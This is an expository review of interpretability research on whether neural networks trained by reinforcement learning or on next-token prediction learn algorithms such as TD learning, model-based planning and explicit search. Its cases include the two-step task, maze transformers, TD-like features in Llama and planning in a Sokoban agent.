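As of October 2026, nobody appears to have identified a reinforcement learning algorithm for control in the weights of a transformer that chooses its own actions and was trained only to maximize return. Researchers have looked inside transformers that choose optimal actions in mazes, but those networks were trained to imitate the correct actions.

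The closest result is by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent searches an unseen tree for a goal at the end of one of the branches. At each step it observes the current node and whether that node is a fork, a dead end or the goal, then moves down a branch or back up. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and the episode ends if it makes the same move twice from the same node.

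Yang and colleagues prove that training on this reward alone can produce depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. The network uses softmax attention with two heads. One head finds the moves the agent has already made at the current node and makes them less likely. The other detects whether the node is a dead end and, if so, makes going up more likely. At a fork, the network has a bias towards going down, so the agent tries each branch in turn. Once it has tried them all, the penalties on those moves outweigh the bias and the agent goes up.

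The proof covers a simplified network in which most of the attention weights are fixed at zero. Training has to start with trees one level deep before moving to two levels. The resulting policy also works on deeper trees. If the goal is more often under some branches than others and training discounts later rewards, the policy learns to try the more likely branches first.

This meets most of the description because the training uses only reward, the network picks the actions, and the procedure can be read from the weights. But the agent searches by moving through the tree, without comparing plans internally before it moves. Unlike SARSA and actor-critic, it also doesn't estimate values or adjust a policy in response to reward. The only reward arrives when the episode ends, so the network can't learn from it within a task.

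## Are the learned algorithms model-free, model-based or neither?

TD learning, SARSA and actor-critic are model-free. They store values or preferences and update them from rewards, without predicting where an action will lead. A model-based learner uses a model of its environment to predict the consequences of its options before it chooses. This takes more computation, but the learner can respond to a change without first experiencing its effects everywhere. Researchers first looked for model-based learning in the choices of recurrent agents, and later inside a transformer that solves mazes.

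### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task in which model-free and model-based learners choose differently. Wang and colleagues gave a simplified version to a recurrent network in 2016. In each trial, the agent chooses left or right. Left leads to a red state with probability 0.75 and to a blue state otherwise, and right does the reverse. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The transition probabilities are the same in every task, but the better state differs, so the agent has to find out which one it is.

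Trials with a rare transition distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the agent chooses left, lands in the blue state and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits the action it took, so it becomes more likely to choose left again. A model-based learner takes into account that right usually leads to blue, so it tends to switch to right. The table shows what each learner tends to do after each kind of trial.

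| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stay | Stay |
| Rare transition, reward | Stay | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Stay |

The people Daw and colleagues tested showed a mixture of the model-free and model-based patterns. Wang and colleagues' network showed the model-based pattern, although they had trained it with a model-free algorithm.

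In 2018, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network of 48 units. Common transitions now had a probability of 0.8, and there was a 2.5 per cent chance before each trial that the better state would change. After 10,000 training episodes of 100 trials each, they froze the weights and again found the model-based pattern, in all eight training runs. They also calculated TD errors from one network's value estimates and compared them with those of a planning algorithm, finding a squared correlation of 0.89. The part of the model-free errors not shared with the planner's errors had almost no correlation with the network's.

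### The same choices without a plan

Even in their first paper, Wang and colleagues doubted that the network was planning. They suspected it was a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task's state. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) had shown by simulation that such systems can produce the model-based pattern.

One of their simulated learners treats the result of the last trial as a cue. It chooses right after a reward in blue or a failure in red, and left after a reward in red or a failure in blue. These four fixed habits reproduce the model-based column of the table. However, this learner ignores everything before the last trial, whereas the 2018 network's choices also depended on earlier trials, as expected of a model-based learner.

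Another learner from Akam and colleagues, the latent-state learner, also passes this test. It tracks the probability that each state is the better one and follows a fixed rule, such as going right when blue is probably better. With the odds of the 2018 task, one reward in blue raises the probability that blue is better from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of a reward is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in blue and 0.18 in red. A planner would use these to calculate an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.692 for going right and 0.308 for going left. The latent-state learner goes right without this calculation. Because the transitions never change, training can build its rule into a network's weights. In the simulations, the latent-state learner earned about as much reward as a model-based one.

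The match in TD errors has the same weakness. The planner in the 2018 comparison also tracked which state was better and derived its expected rewards from that belief. A network that tracks the belief and estimates values accurately should therefore produce similar errors whether or not it plans.

Alver and Precup argue that we should expect model-based behaviour, because an agent needs a model of a task's transitions and rewards to keep accurate beliefs about it. In the two-step task, however, the belief update doesn't need the transition probabilities. The left action leads to the red state equally often whichever state is better, so this probability cancels out of Bayes' rule. Belief tracking can explain the network's choices here, but it doesn't require working out where an action leads.

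In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) examined the activity of recurrent networks trained on the two-stage task. The activity fell into groups according to the last state and reward. Within each group it formed a curve, and positions along the curve roughly corresponded to the action probabilities. Both model-based and latent-state algorithms fitted the networks' choices well, but only the latent-state algorithm's trial-by-trial probabilities agreed with the networks'. With more training, the activity moved closer to the latent-state representation.

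The usual model-based learner differs from a latent-state learner in that it keeps a separate value for each state and updates only the one it visits. Suppose five visits to blue and then two visits to red all bring no reward. A model-based learner with starting values of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5 then values blue at 0.016 and red at 0.125, so it still prefers red. A latent-state learner treats failures in red as evidence for blue. With the odds of the 2018 task, it gives only a 0.29 probability that red is better, so it tries to reach blue.

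This still does not rule out a planner that tracks the hidden state, like the one in the 2018 comparison. Such a planner would make the same choices as the latent-state learner if both always took the action they rated higher.

Changing the task can rule out some habits. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the transitions occasionally reverse, so that left starts leading to blue. A fixed rule such as "go right when blue is better" then fails. But a network trained on many such tasks could track which color is better and which way the transitions currently run, and learn a fixed response to each of the four combinations. So success on even this version wouldn't prove that the network plans.

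In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) offer a more systematic behavioural test. They search for histories on which the candidate algorithms disagree, and fix this set of histories before examining the transformer's choices. Like any behavioural fit, the test finds only the closest candidate, and the right algorithm may not be on the list. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) modelled animals' choices in tasks that included the two-step task. Networks of one to four units predicted these choices better than any of more than 30 established model-free, model-based and Bayesian models.

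### A transformer in two kinds of maze

Wang and colleagues thought that more varied tasks might produce more explicit planning. They cited earlier recurrent networks that were trained on random mazes and learned to approximate dynamic programming, a standard planning method. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked for planning inside a transformer that solves unfamiliar mazes. It had three layers and represented each input position with 512 numbers.

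The network learned through the supervised pretraining method of Lee and colleagues, so its training target was always the optimal action. It receives a record of moves made by a separate, mostly random exploration policy. Each move is one "memory token" containing the state, the action, the next state and the reward. The last token is the query, which contains the agent's current state, and the network has to output the best action from that state. Memory tokens can draw on earlier memory tokens but not on the query, so their contents don't depend on the query state.

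One set of tasks used five-by-five grids, with the reward in a different square each time. The other used mazes shaped like binary trees, in which each state led to a left child, a right child or back to its parent, and the reward was at the end of a branch. The training trees had some branches missing, and the test tree was complete, with seven levels and 127 states. In both sets, every new task represented the states by new random vectors of ten numbers, which were similar for neighbouring states. The network therefore couldn't recognise a state from an earlier task.

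In the grids, the transformer came close to the maximum return after a record with only one reward. Fang and Rajan trained two Q-learning agents to convergence on the same record, one with a table of values and one with a neural network, and both did worse. The comparison shows how much the transformer gained from its earlier training, since the Q-learning agents started each maze with no prior knowledge.

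The source of the transformer's advantage is clearer in the trees. The table-based agent did about as well as the transformer from states that appear in the record before a reward, but worse from states that appear only after the last reward. Q-learning passes value backward along recorded moves, and no recorded moves lead from those later states to the reward. The transformer could infer the reverse of a recorded move. For example, if going to the parent leads from state X to state Y, then one of Y's child moves leads back to X.

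The transformer also found shortcuts in the grids. Fang and Rajan gave it a record of a roundabout route from a start to the reward, in two layouts with 100 sets of state vectors each. It took a shortest route in over 60 per cent of the tests, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance, and these routes often crossed squares that were not in the record. Finding shortcuts is often taken as a sign of planning, so Fang and Rajan next examined the network's activations.

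### Looking for values and for routes

If the network were model-free in the usual sense, its activations should contain the value of the current state. Fang and Rajan defined this value as γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the reward, and trained linear probes to read it from the query token.

In the grids, the probes worked well, with an average error as low as 0.04 at a discount of 0.8. But they worked even better when the researchers calculated the values from straight-line distance instead of the number of steps. For a reward two squares up and two squares to the right, the agent needs four steps, which gives a value of 0.41. The straight-line distance is 2.83, which gives 0.53. An agent that can't move diagonally should base its values on the number of steps. The probes were therefore probably decoding the layout of the grid, from which a linear probe can approximate values that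 the network never computes.

In the trees, value could be decoded with the probes only within two or three steps of the reward. The probes were accurate at a discount factor of 0.4, but values discounted that steeply give no useful guidance further away. At 0.8, where values would be useful from further away, the probes explained at most 53 per cent of the variance. A network could still rank its actions without representing the value of its state, so this test doesn't rule out every use of values.

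A model-based planner has to use the states between its current position and the goal, whether it plans forward, backward or by joining segments from the middle. Fang and Rajan therefore tested for planning by checking whether the agent used these states at decision time, by which they mean during the computation in the query token.

Their first method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Memory tokens near the present state and near the goal contributed a lot, and those in between contributed little or nothing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method compares the real input with a baseline, and their baseline left out only the recorded actions. The method therefore measured only what those actions contributed. If the network linked moves by their states, it could have used the intermediate tokens without this appearing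 in the results.

In their second test, they blocked the query's attention to every memory token that involved a given state, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the network's answer became. Blocking the intermediate states made no difference in either kind of maze. The network could get the same information through another layer, but the two tests together make it unlikely that the query token reconstructs the route step by step.

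### A map and a direction

For the grids, Fang and Rajan propose that the network uses three steps:

1. It places the states on a flat map by linking neighbouring moves in the record.
2. It works out the angle from the present state to the goal.
3. It chooses the action closest to that angle.

Suppose the agent is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 3). The goal is three squares right and two up, about 34 degrees above horizontal, so the agent moves right. It can choose this move without computing which squares it will cross later.

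By the second layer, linear probes could decode the agent's position and the angle to the goal from the query token. They could also decode positions and angles from the memory tokens. Blocking attention to memories near the agent or the goal made the answers worse when done in the second layer, but not in the first or third, which suggests that the second layer computes the angle. Attention among the memory tokens was mostly between nearby states in the first layer and more spread out in the second. This fits a process that first links neighbouring moves and then assembles the whole map.

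The map stayed largely intact when the researchers deleted all rewards from the record, so the network can build it without a goal. States in the same grid position also had similar activations across tasks, even though their input vectors were unrelated. The network seems to fit each new set of vectors to a grid layout it learned in training.

Whether this is model-based depends on the definition. The map is a kind of model, and the shortcuts show that the network can use it to reach squares by routes it has never seen. But the network doesn't work out a sequence of future states. It can follow a direction instead of a plan only because these grids have no internal walls, and it would walk into a wall that was in its way.

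### Tags on the path to the reward

In the trees, a direction on a flat map is of little use, but the best move from nearly every state is to the parent. Only six of the 127 states, those on the path from the root (the top of the tree) down to the reward, require a move to a left or right child. When Fang and Rajan deleted the rewards from the record, the network went to the parent from every state except the root, so this is its default.

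One proposal is that the network tags its memories of moves on the path to the reward. When a query arrives, the network looks for tagged memories that involve the current state. If it finds any, it reads the correct child move from them. Otherwise, it goes to the parent.

Several experiments support this account. Fang and Rajan forced the query in the last layer to attend only to memories that involved the present state, and the output didn't change, so these memories must already contain enough information for the decision. Probes could decode from each memory whether its move lay on the path to the reward and which action would undo that move.

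The researchers then narrowed the query's attention further. When it could attend only to memories of moves along the path, the output stayed the same, whether those moves led towards the reward or away from it. When it could attend only to memories of moves off the path, the answers got worse. This is better evidence than the probes alone because it shows that the decision depends on the kind of memory that carries the tag. It doesn't prove that the tag itself matters, since the researchers didn't add or remove a tag while leaving the rest of the memory unchanged.

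The network needs the opposite action because of the order of events. A memory token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the network can't tag a move that the agent made before it found the reward. But the agent has to go back up to leave the end of a branch, and this adds new memories of the same path after the reward, now as moves from child to parent. For the agent to go down again, the network has to know whether each move started from a left or a right child.

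### Planning before the query arrives

Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither value gradients nor path planning to make decisions, and that its strategy doesn't fit the usual division into model-free and model-based learning. This conclusion is too broad in the case of the trees.

Fang and Rajan used probes to check the tags layer by layer. The probes became accurate in earlier layers for memories close to the reward and for those furthest from it, and in later layers for memories at intermediate distances. The furthest memories are easy to classify because every state on the path from the reward to the top of the tree is within six steps of the reward, so anything further away must be off the path. Fang and Rajan infer that the tags spread outward from the reward as the network links one move to another.

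A backward planner does much the same. It starts at the goal, marks the state that leads to it, then marks the state that leads to that one, and continues until it reaches the start. Dynamic programming also works back from the goal, and its results can guide an agent from any starting state. The transformer's tags also don't depend on the starting state, because memory tokens receive no information from the query. By the time the transformer has to answer the query, it has already worked out the route and only needs to look up the answer.

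The blocking experiment couldn't detect this, because it cut the connections from the query to the memories but not those among the memories. The finding that the network doesn't plan therefore applies only to decision time. A direct test would block attention between the memories of intermediate moves and check whether the tags further up the path disappear.

The resemblance to backward planning has limits. Only the first two layers can spread the tags, because changes to the memory tokens in the third layer come too late to affect the output. The path has six steps, so the tags must advance more than one step per layer. The network may link several moves at once, or it may estimate a state's distance from the reward by how similar their vectors are. Fang and Rajan trained another network on vectors without this similarity and found comparable representations and contributions, but they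 didn't repeat the analysis of the tags.

A tree also has only one route between any two states, so the network never has to compare routes. A maze with several routes to the reward would test whether it can, as would the puzzle game Sokoban, where other researchers have looked for planning inside agents.

The gridworld result is therefore the better example of a method that is neither model-free nor model-based in the usual sense. The tree result is closer to model-based planning done early, with the plan's results stored in memory.

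### Correct answers and convenient mazes

The network learned both methods through supervised pretraining, so it didn't have to discover good routes by earning rewards. It also didn't explore, because a separate policy had produced the record. Reinforcement pretraining might lead to the same methods, but this experiment can't show that.

Simple methods also worked unusually well in the mazes. All the grids had the same open layout, so heading straight for the goal always worked. In the trees, moving to the parent was right in almost every state. Because these rules were enough, training did little to favor a general planner. A network trained on mazes with walls, loops or one-way passages might need one.

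Fang and Rajan analysed only the best of several trained networks for each kind of maze. A network trained on tree mazes with six layers instead of three showed similar representations and again relied mainly on memories near the agent and the goal. Fang and Rajan contrast their conclusion with earlier claims that recurrent agents plan, but the two sets of experiments differ in architecture, training and task, so we can't infer from the transformer how the recurrent networks worked. For the two-step task, the best evidence comes from Ji-An and Mattar's recurrent networks, which tracked the hidden state and showed no clear sign of planning.

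## Do language models compute prediction errors when they learn from reward in a prompt?

Researchers design the tasks for a meta-trained agent and supply rewards or correct answers to train on. A large language model instead learns mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text, with no specified task distribution and no reward for playing a game well. Text contains many records of people trying things and learning from the results, which may work as an accidental task distribution. But nobody can write down the prior this implies, so we can't calculate a Bayes-optimal agent to compare the model with.

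Language models can nevertheless improve when their prompts contain rewards. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports that several models gave better answers when their prompts included their earlier attempts and a numerical score for each. According to *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), researchers largely attribute this kind of learning to a reinforcement learning algorithm that the network runs in its forward pass. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for such an algorithm in a language model.

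### A two-step game in words

Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, play a game in which it picks left or right twice per episode. The first pick leads to an apple or an orange and never earns points. After the second pick, Llama receives points and the episode ends. The same picks always have the same results. The prompt opens with "You are an optimal reinforcement learning agent" and lists every earlier pick and its outcome.

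Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes. The researchers chose Llama's actions at random in the first seven episodes of each run so that it saw a range of outcomes. Llama then scored well above chance and often found the best policy. A smaller version with 8 billion weights stayed at about chance.

The researchers then compared Llama's picks with those of Q-learning, whose TD error is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

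Suppose left leads to the apple, and picking right there earns 9 points. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all values starting at zero, the first 9 points raise the value of "right at the apple" to 0.9. The value of going left doesn't change yet, because the apple had no value when Llama reached it. The next time Llama goes left, the error is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and the value of going left rises to 0.089. A "myopic" version with γ = 0 never makes this second update, so it learns what to pick at each fruit but not which fruit to go to.

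Each model's fit is measured by the negative log-likelihood of Llama's picks, so lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, the myopic version 2,864, and a model that repeats frequent earlier picks 5,745.

The gap between Q-learning and the myopic version is small but statistically reliable (p = 0.001 across the 100 runs). Llama made 4,600 picks itself, so a gap of 135 means Q-learning gave a typical pick a probability at most 3 per cent higher, such as 0.55 instead of 0.535. The repetition model was a weak comparison because it did worse than guessing.

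Q-learning also fitted better than a look-up model, which prefers whatever Llama did in the same state during its best episode so far. But the researchers didn't fit a model-based planner, which would prefer left as soon as it had seen the 9 points. The standard two-step task uses rare transitions to distinguish planners from model-free learners, and this deterministic version has none.

### Finding a feature that resembles the TD error

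To look inside Llama, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. Llama has 80 blocks, or layers, and for each token they pass along a vector of 8,192 numbers called the residual stream. One number in this vector often contributes to several unrelated concepts, and one concept often spreads over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns each vector h into a list of features, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds h from the list, much as one can describe a chord by naming its few notes. Training lowers

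‖h − rebuilt h‖² + β · (sum of the feature activations)²

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. The features come without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each block, using 18,000 vectors recorded at the word "pick", just before an action. Some vectors came from versions of the game where the points or the paths changed midway, because such changes cause large TD errors. They then correlated every feature with the values and errors of their Q-learning model. A feature in block 34 correlated best with the TD error, at 0.58. In the runs they plotted, both this feature and the TD error jumped when the game changed.

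A few dozen features were active in each block, so this one was the best of roughly 2,000. Luck can't explain a correlation of 0.58, because the best of 2,000 unrelated features would reach little more than 0.1 even if only 1,000 of the recordings were independent. But the correlation leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained, and the feature may instead track something related to the TD error, such as the size of the last reward or whether something unusual has happened.

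The researchers also chose their definition of the error partly because it matched Llama's activations. They averaged the error over the last four transitions because this "gave a good behavioral and representational fit". They did not report the same analysis on an untrained network, the control that revealed the reservoir effect in recurrent agents.

A feature like this could also arise without TD learning. Q-learning needs running estimates because it discards each experience after using it. Llama has every past outcome in its prompt, so it could average them directly for each option. Comparing the latest outcome with that average would give a number much like a TD error, even if Llama never used it to update a value estimate.

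### Switching the feature off

The researchers then set the TD-like feature to zero in the autoencoder's reconstruction of the block 34 vector, and replaced the original vector with this reconstruction before each pick. Llama scored significantly worse, and its picks looked less like Q-learning. As a control, they switched off the feature in the same block that correlated least with the TD error, and this did not make the picks less like Q-learning. When they multiplied the TD-like feature by −10, features in later blocks matched the Q-values and TD errors less well.

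These results show that Llama's play depends on the feature. But the control is weak, because a feature unrelated to the TD error may have little effect on its play in this game. A feature of similar strength that tracks something else, such as which fruit Llama has reached, would be a better control.

The lesion also doesn't show that the feature performs the update. If the feature signalled only that the last episode went badly, removing it could do the same damage. In Q-learning, a positive error after going left makes left more likely next time. The researchers could have checked for this effect by increasing the feature's activation after one particular choice and seeing whether Llama came to favour that choice, but they report no such test.

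Even when a probe can read information from a model's activations, changing those activations doesn't always control the model's behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe on the activations of the last few reasoning tokens predicted how firmly an agent had settled on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A baseline that used only length reached 0.64. The researchers then added a direction associated with a target action to the same activations. The agent switched to the target in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size.

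### Predicting another learner's moves

In their second task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to reach a goal in a five-by-five grid. They gave Llama the record of each agent's moves and rewards and measured how well it predicted the next move. Its predictions improved as the record grew. Replacing the rewards with random ones made the predictions worse, so Llama was doing more than memorising sequences of moves.

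Some features now correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or more. Switching off four of them, each in a different block, made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while control lesions in the same blocks had very little effect.

These correlations are larger than in the first task, but they are less direct evidence of how Llama itself learns from reward. Llama had to predict a Q-learning agent, and tracking the agent's values could help with that. The setting resembles algorithm distillation, except that Llama had no special training on learning histories. TD errors also tend to shrink as an agent learns, so a feature that tracks position in the record would correlate with them to some extent.

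The look-up model predicted the moves in this grid about as well as Llama, because the agents always started from the same square and settled into a fixed route. The researchers therefore used a seven-by-seven grid with random starting squares. The look-up model's accuracy fell to around chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. Llama also predicted moves well in squares it had seen only in the middle of other routes.

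Demircan and colleagues take this as further evidence of TD learning. The result rules out simple copying, but the prompt gives each position as coordinates. Llama could compare the coordinates of the current square with those of the goal and predict a move toward the goal, as Fang and Rajan's transformer seems to do in open grids. This method would also work from new starting squares, and it needs no TD errors. Demircan and colleagues didn't test this alternative.

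### Prediction errors without reward

TD learning can also estimate how often an agent will visit each state. The successor representation is a table M in which M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s. In the earlier cycle between states A and B, with a discount of 0.9, an agent that starts in A can expect 5.26 discounted visits to A and 4.74 to B. These are the same numbers that turned the rewards for leaving A and B into the value of A. The TD error for a whole row of the table is

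(1 for the current state, 0 for the others) + γ · M(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

The researchers tested for this with a network of 15 nodes in three communities. Each node had four neighbours and a random name, such as "cake" or "horse". Llama read the names along a random walk of 401 steps and predicted each next name. Its accuracy reached 24.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that is the highest average any method can achieve when the four neighbours are equally likely to come next.

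Llama's activations reflected the graph's larger layout, even though predicting the next name requires only a list of neighbours. From about block 20, a linear probe could identify which nodes connected one community to another. The best-matching features correlated at 0.62 with the successor representation and at 0.49 with a table of one-step transition probabilities. The gap was wider for the errors, with correlations of 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for a measure of surprise based on the one-step probabilities. A different similarity measure, which compares whole sets of activations without an autoencoder, gave the same ranking.

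The comparison shows that Llama represents more than immediate neighbours, but not that it learned the layout by TD. A model can also compute the successor representation by averaging what followed earlier visits to a node, with less weight on later steps, and attention is well suited to this. The TD error also includes a marker for the current node, so a feature that only identifies the node might correlate with that error.

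When the researchers switched off the best TD-like feature, in block 64, accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent, still far above the 6.7 per cent expected from guessing among 15 names. Later blocks then matched the successor representation less well, although their match with the TD error quickly recovered. If TD errors build the successor representation, one might expect it to recover too, but perhaps too few blocks remained.

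### Other models and a simpler mechanism

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on two other language models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The results in the grid and the network of names closely resembled Llama's. Both models were worse than Llama at the two-step game, yet their features correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's did. A model can therefore have TD-like features without being good at learning from reward. The researchers tested behaviour and correlations in these two models but did not repeat the lesions. As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published an attempt, successful or not, to replicate the lesions on a newer model.

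The researchers say they don't know how Llama produces these features. In the small transformers of Wang, Blaser and colleagues, the weights show where each error comes from and how it changes the next estimate. Nobody has traced the corresponding steps in Llama, so the evidence is consistent with TD learning but doesn't establish that Llama uses it.

*Reward Is Enough* found evidence, though only correlational, of a mechanism that may be simpler than computing prediction errors. In a creative writing task, Qwen3-32B could see its earlier answers, each with a score of 1 or 10. Many attention heads in its last 32 layers attended more to the high-scoring answers, and others attended more to the low-scoring ones. A model could improve by imitating the high-scoring answers and avoiding ones like the low-scoring answers, without predicting any score.

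### Value and "dopamine" neurons during reasoning

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) look for prediction errors in a model as it reasons through a problem. They describe two groups of neurons, by which they mean individual numbers in the residual stream, and compare them to the brain's reward system. "Value neurons" carry information about whether the model will answer correctly, and "dopamine neurons" respond when its chances of doing so improve or worsen.

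To find the value neurons, the researchers trained a small two-layer probe to predict success from the model's activations, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They then removed the probe's least important inputs. With less than 1 per cent of its inputs left, the probe predicted success about as well as before, even when it read the activations before the model began its answer. This held for models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Gemma families.

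The predictions were only modestly accurate. Xu and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, where guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than the value neurons on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard a question looks.

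The lesions had far larger effects. Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, normally gets 75.2 per cent on a test called MATH500. The researchers set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time:

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
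| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |

A fall to 1.2 per cent looks more like general damage than the loss of a confidence estimate, because a model that can't judge its chances should still do some of the mathematics. Some numbers in the residual stream are unusually large or important for reasons unrelated to value. Xu and colleagues tested four such groups in layer 2, and the most damaging lowered the score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. They still list large activations and the stability of the probe as possible confounds. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but don't report its results.

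The evidence for dopamine neurons is weaker. In plotted examples, the activation of one neuron in layer 5 of a 14-billion-parameter model peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. For a more systematic test, the researchers trained probes to predict the TD error of each reasoning step, which is the change in the estimated chance of success. The average rank correlation between the predictions and the TD errors was 0.28 at best, when they excluded steps with small errors, and 0.15 when they excluded fewer steps.

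Even this weak signal helped in choosing between reasoning steps. The researchers had models generate four possible continuations at each paragraph break and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for picking at random. Code outside the models made these choices, so the result does not show that the models themselves use the signal this way.

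The study concerns confidence during reasoning, not learning from reward in a prompt. The model never receives a reward while it works. The researchers grade its final answer and use the grades to train their probes. When a dopamine neuron's activity drops after a mistake, this may reflect a lower chance of success, but the model has no later attempt in which it could use this information to choose better.

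Many of the top value neurons were already present before reward training. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning and found that about 44 per cent of the top value neurons were the same, against about 1 per cent expected by chance.

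## Has explicit search been found inside agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Explicit search has been found in a limited form inside agents trained by reinforcement learning. Explicit search generates several possible courses of action, compares them and keeps the better ones. The clearest evidence comes from agents trained on one game, Sokoban, not from meta-trained learners. Researchers found competing routes in a Sokoban agent's memory, along with a way of abandoning routes that fail and a competition between the rest. But that competition is local, and they haven't shown that any part of the network scores a whole plan.

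In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for each step.

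The agent sees the whole board, and the rules are the same in every level, so unlike a meta-trained agent, it has no hidden facts to discover from its rewards. But every level has a new layout, so memorised moves are of little use.

### A network laid out like the board

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is arranged in a grid. Each layer of the DRC stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them from the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. A channel is one of these 32 numbers taken across the whole board. A kernel is the small grid of weights that carries activity from one channel to another, or to the next square.

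The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It contains no model of the game and no search algorithm, and the researchers trained it on reward with a model-free actor-critic method. After a billion steps it solved 99 per cent of unseen levels. I2A, an agent with built-in machinery for simulating future moves, solved 84 per cent.

The first hint of planning was that the network did better with more time to compute before acting. Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the network kept running on the same picture. On levels of medium difficulty, the solve rate rose by about 5 per cent. A simpler LSTM without the map-like memory did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured a gain of 4.7 per cent from six such steps in their replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network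 that plays Sokoban*.

A fixed reflex wouldn't improve with more time, so the network must build up its answer gradually, but it could do that without planning. The transformers that run TD updates also become more accurate with more layers, even though they don't compare options. The network might also improve just because it needs a few steps to fill its initially blank memory.

A later experiment makes the second explanation less likely. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built levels in which a corridor has a box and a target at its far end, and another box next to a target at its entrance. Pushing the box at the entrance onto its target looks like easy progress, but it seals the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was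 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. A process that works its way along the corridor would explain why longer corridors required more steps, but a general warm-up period wouldn't.

### A plan drawn on the map

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC network for 250 million steps and then looked for a plan in its memory. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and trained linear probes to read two things about each square:

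- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and if so from which direction;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and if so in which direction.

Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square, and classified the square as up, down, left, right or never. These probes performed far better than probes that received the picture of the board instead. Adding the numbers from neighbouring squares hardly improved performance, so the network stores the plan for a square in the numbers for that square.

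The researchers also tested whether the agent represents its plan as an ordered list of its next ten actions. Probes for each of these actions did only slightly better than probes applied to the board itself. The plan is therefore more like a set of directions marked on the board than an ordered list of moves.

Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows after each run through the layers and watched plans form. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time, until they met. The agent then replaced some routes. In one level, its first plan sent a box down a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few runs later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target, and the agent later rerouted one of them to a free target.

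The researchers chose these examples by hand, but they also measured 1,000 episodes and found that the decoded plans predicted what the agent later did steadily better over five thinking steps. Plans also formed when the researchers removed the agent from the level, so they don't depend on the agent being able to act.

When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another. It was less reliable when removing a wall opened up a shorter route. In two of the five published examples, it kept the longer route, whereas a search that compared all the available routes would have switched. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking.

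### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the arrows guide the agent, Bush and colleagues changed them. Each probe has a vector w for each of its five answers. Adding this vector to the numbers g at a square,

new g = g + w

makes the memory look more as if that answer were true there.

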